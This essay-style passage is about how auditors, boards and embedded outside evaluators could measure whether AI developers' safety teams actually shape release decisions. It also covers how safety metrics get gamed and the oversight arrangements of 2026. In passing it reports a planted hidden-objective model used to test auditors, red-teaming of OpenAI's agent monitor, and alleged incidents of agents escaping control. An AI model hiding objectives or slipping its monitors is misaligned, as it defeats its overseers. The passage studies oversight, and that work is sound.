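A count of blocked releases can make a strong safety team look the same as a weak one. For example, two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release five models in a year and block none. Alder's safety team reports 30 findings, most of them during training. Researchers fix 27, and the company accepts the other three, which are minor. When executives meet to discuss each launch, no remaining problem justifies blocking it. Birch's team reports only two findings all year, both about clumsy refusals.

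Birch's testers may report few problems because its models are unusually safe, because they lack time or skill, or because they have given up reporting problems that nobody fixes. If the team finished only a third of its planned tests, lack of time is a likely explanation. If outsiders find 11 serious flaws in Birch's models after launch and 2 in Alder's, Birch's short list of findings looks much less reassuring, unless Birch has more users looking for flaws. An auditor can also ask testers in confidence what they noticed and chose not to report.

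A more direct check is to plant a flaw. Someone outside the safety team trains a known fault into a copy of the model, and a board member checks whether the testers find it and whether their report reaches the executives. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The experiment tested investigative methods, so it did not show whether a company would act on such a finding. Planting flaws also takes testing time, so a developer could reasonably do it only once or twice a year.

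### How people can game the measures

Managers and safety staff can both make these numbers look better than they should.

| Measure | How people can game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate | Developers make a cosmetic change and mark the finding as fixed | Rerun the original test on the released model |
| Severity ratings | Managers press for a lower rating on a flaw they do not want to fix | Have a second person rate the finding without knowing the outcome |
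| Lead time | Testers send a vague early warning and add the details later | Start counting when the finding is specific enough to act on |
| Test completion | The team plans fewer tests or removes difficult ones | Keep the first plan and require a reason for each removal |
| Explained overrides | Executives persuade the team to soften its recommendation, so there is no override to record | Keep every draft |
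| Resources per release | The company relabels other staff as safety staff, or calls a release an update | Count hours spent on safety work, and include updates |

A softened recommendation is especially hard to detect. Suppose a safety lead drafts a recommendation against release on Monday, talks to the head of research on Tuesday, and on Wednesday recommends release with extra monitoring. The log will contain no override. She may have changed her recommendation because she learned that the monitor works better than she thought, or because she learned that her objection would annoy someone important. An auditor can use the drafts to identify which conversation to ask about, but not to find out what was said.

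### Internal auditors and the board

Many large companies use the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, to decide who checks whom. The first line does the work and manages its risks. The second sets standards, monitors the work and challenges it. The third, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

At an AI developer, researchers and the testers embedded with them would belong to the first line, and separate safety reviewers to the second. Neither group should be the main judge of the safety team's influence, because researchers have an interest in saying they listen to the team and reviewers in saying their advice matters. An internal auditor has less at stake, as long as the executives she examines do not control her pay.

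Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the three-lines model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI*. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), he argued that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest at an AI developer, where few auditors could tell whether a change to a model's training had removed a behaviour or hidden it. Schuett's case rests mainly on established practice in other industries, which is a good reason to try internal audit but doesn't show that it works at AI developers.

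In the invented year, an auditor could read all 8 severe findings and pick 8 of the 24 fixes at random. For each fix, she would find the original test, identify the model version that contains the change and ask someone outside the team to rerun the test. If 4 of the 24 fixes had failed, her sample would have about an 83% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 20/24 × 19/23 × … × 13/17). She could do most of this without being able to train a model.

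Her report should go to a board committee along with the original records. OpenAI's directors particularly need them. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from the company. The campaign considers the most important to be a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Directors can hardly do that if they receive only a slide stating that the safety review is complete. They need to know which severe findings executives accepted and what the safety team first recommended.

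### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Evaluators with this access could compare what a company publishes with what its staff wrote at the time. How much they can tell the public depends on their contracts.

Anthropic and OpenAI at first seemed to agree that evaluators should control their own reports. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text of reports.

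#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

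Customer data and legally privileged information are off limits. The exclusion for privileged information could make the safety team's influence harder to judge. A company's lawyers may take part in a difficult launch decision, and part of the record that best explains an override might then be privileged.

METR had already seen some of Anthropic's internal criticism. For a 2025 review of the company's sabotage risk report, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a draft internal review, five passages missing from the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator who has both the internal criticism and the final report can check whether the criticism changed the report. To find out whether it changed a release, she would also need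 records of the launch decision.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers provide access and free use of their models. It still depends on developers' goodwill for that access.

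#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can see records of interventions in training and behaviours that OpenAI's monitoring flagged, so it may be able to tell whether a warning led researchers to change a model. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

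thezvi objects that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. One later assessment might come close. Transluce's first job is a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but the two organisations also intend to run an eight-week assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. If it goes ahead, it would be the most direct outside look yet announced at whether OpenAI's tests affect what the company releases.

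Influence is harder to judge when assessors have limited access to staff and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If a recommendation was being softened, an evaluator would expect to see it in those messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

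Apollo also cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that her manager asked her to drop a finding, and there is no written record. If OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers may never learn what she said. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from false accusations, but it also favours people who leave no record. Staff may also hesitate to talk to assessors at all. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October blamed their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators.

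*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. The published report should still describe the original problem and give the date of the fix, so that readers can tell whether the assessor's work changed anything.

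Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Neither project set out to establish how often OpenAI had acted on warnings from its own safety staff. That would take an investigation with access to old findings and to the people who received them.

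### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. This arrangement resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added.

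Under the accord, auditors check whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is a weak test of the safety team's influence, because an auditor could confirm that a monitor catches dangerous behaviour without asking whether executives launched the model against the team's advice. The board committee is better placed to ask, because the companies also agreed that it would make sure the problems auditors identify are fixed.

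Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an evaluator and agree a scope that suits it. ITPro reports that OpenAI counts its November assessments towards its commitments under the accord. The federal government may ask for more later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that a new Super Intelligence Force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around the beginning of February 2027.

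State legislation could make audits more regular. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could learn a great deal about a safety team's influence by reading accepted findings and overrides, but would learn little by only comparing a system card with the company's published framework. It is unconfirmed whether the Illinois auditors will be able to read those records. California's AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors, which would make it easier to check who is conducting audits but would not give anyone access to company records.

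Audits would also be easier to compare if each stated how much the auditor had seen. AVERI, an organisation Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding paper had 47 co-authors and argued that credible audits depend on deep access.

Governments can also demand records during an investigation, though they may not get them quickly. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

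The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An investigator could start measuring the safety team's influence by checking how many of these incidents followed a warning from safety staff, who received each warning and what they did about it.

### Who can see the decision records

The table separates people who can read a company's internal decisions from those who must rely on what it publishes.

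| Who checks | Access to internal decision records | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Full, if the board insists on it | Usually nothing; they report to the board |
| Board committee | Can demand them, but may receive only summaries | Whatever the board agrees to release |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably broad, except for privileged material | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
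| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unconfirmed; it is reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Records of interventions in training; no announced access to launch decisions | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Information on release decisions planned for early 2027 | Nothing about internal-only models from its first assessment |
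| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| State attorney general | Can demand them by subpoena | Evidence in a lawsuit, unless a court seals it |
| Journalists and the public | Only published or leaked records | Mostly up to them |

People outside the company can still learn something from published documents. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader evaluations and varied outside testing. A wide range of tests is useful, but Birch could publish a long list of tests too, so readers would also need to know what happened after the tests found something.

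A developer could publish a severity table like the one for the invented year, using its own counts. The counts don't have to reveal how any flaw works or which model had it. If the table showed that the company had accepted five severe findings, readers could ask why, and an embedded evaluator could confirm that there were only five.
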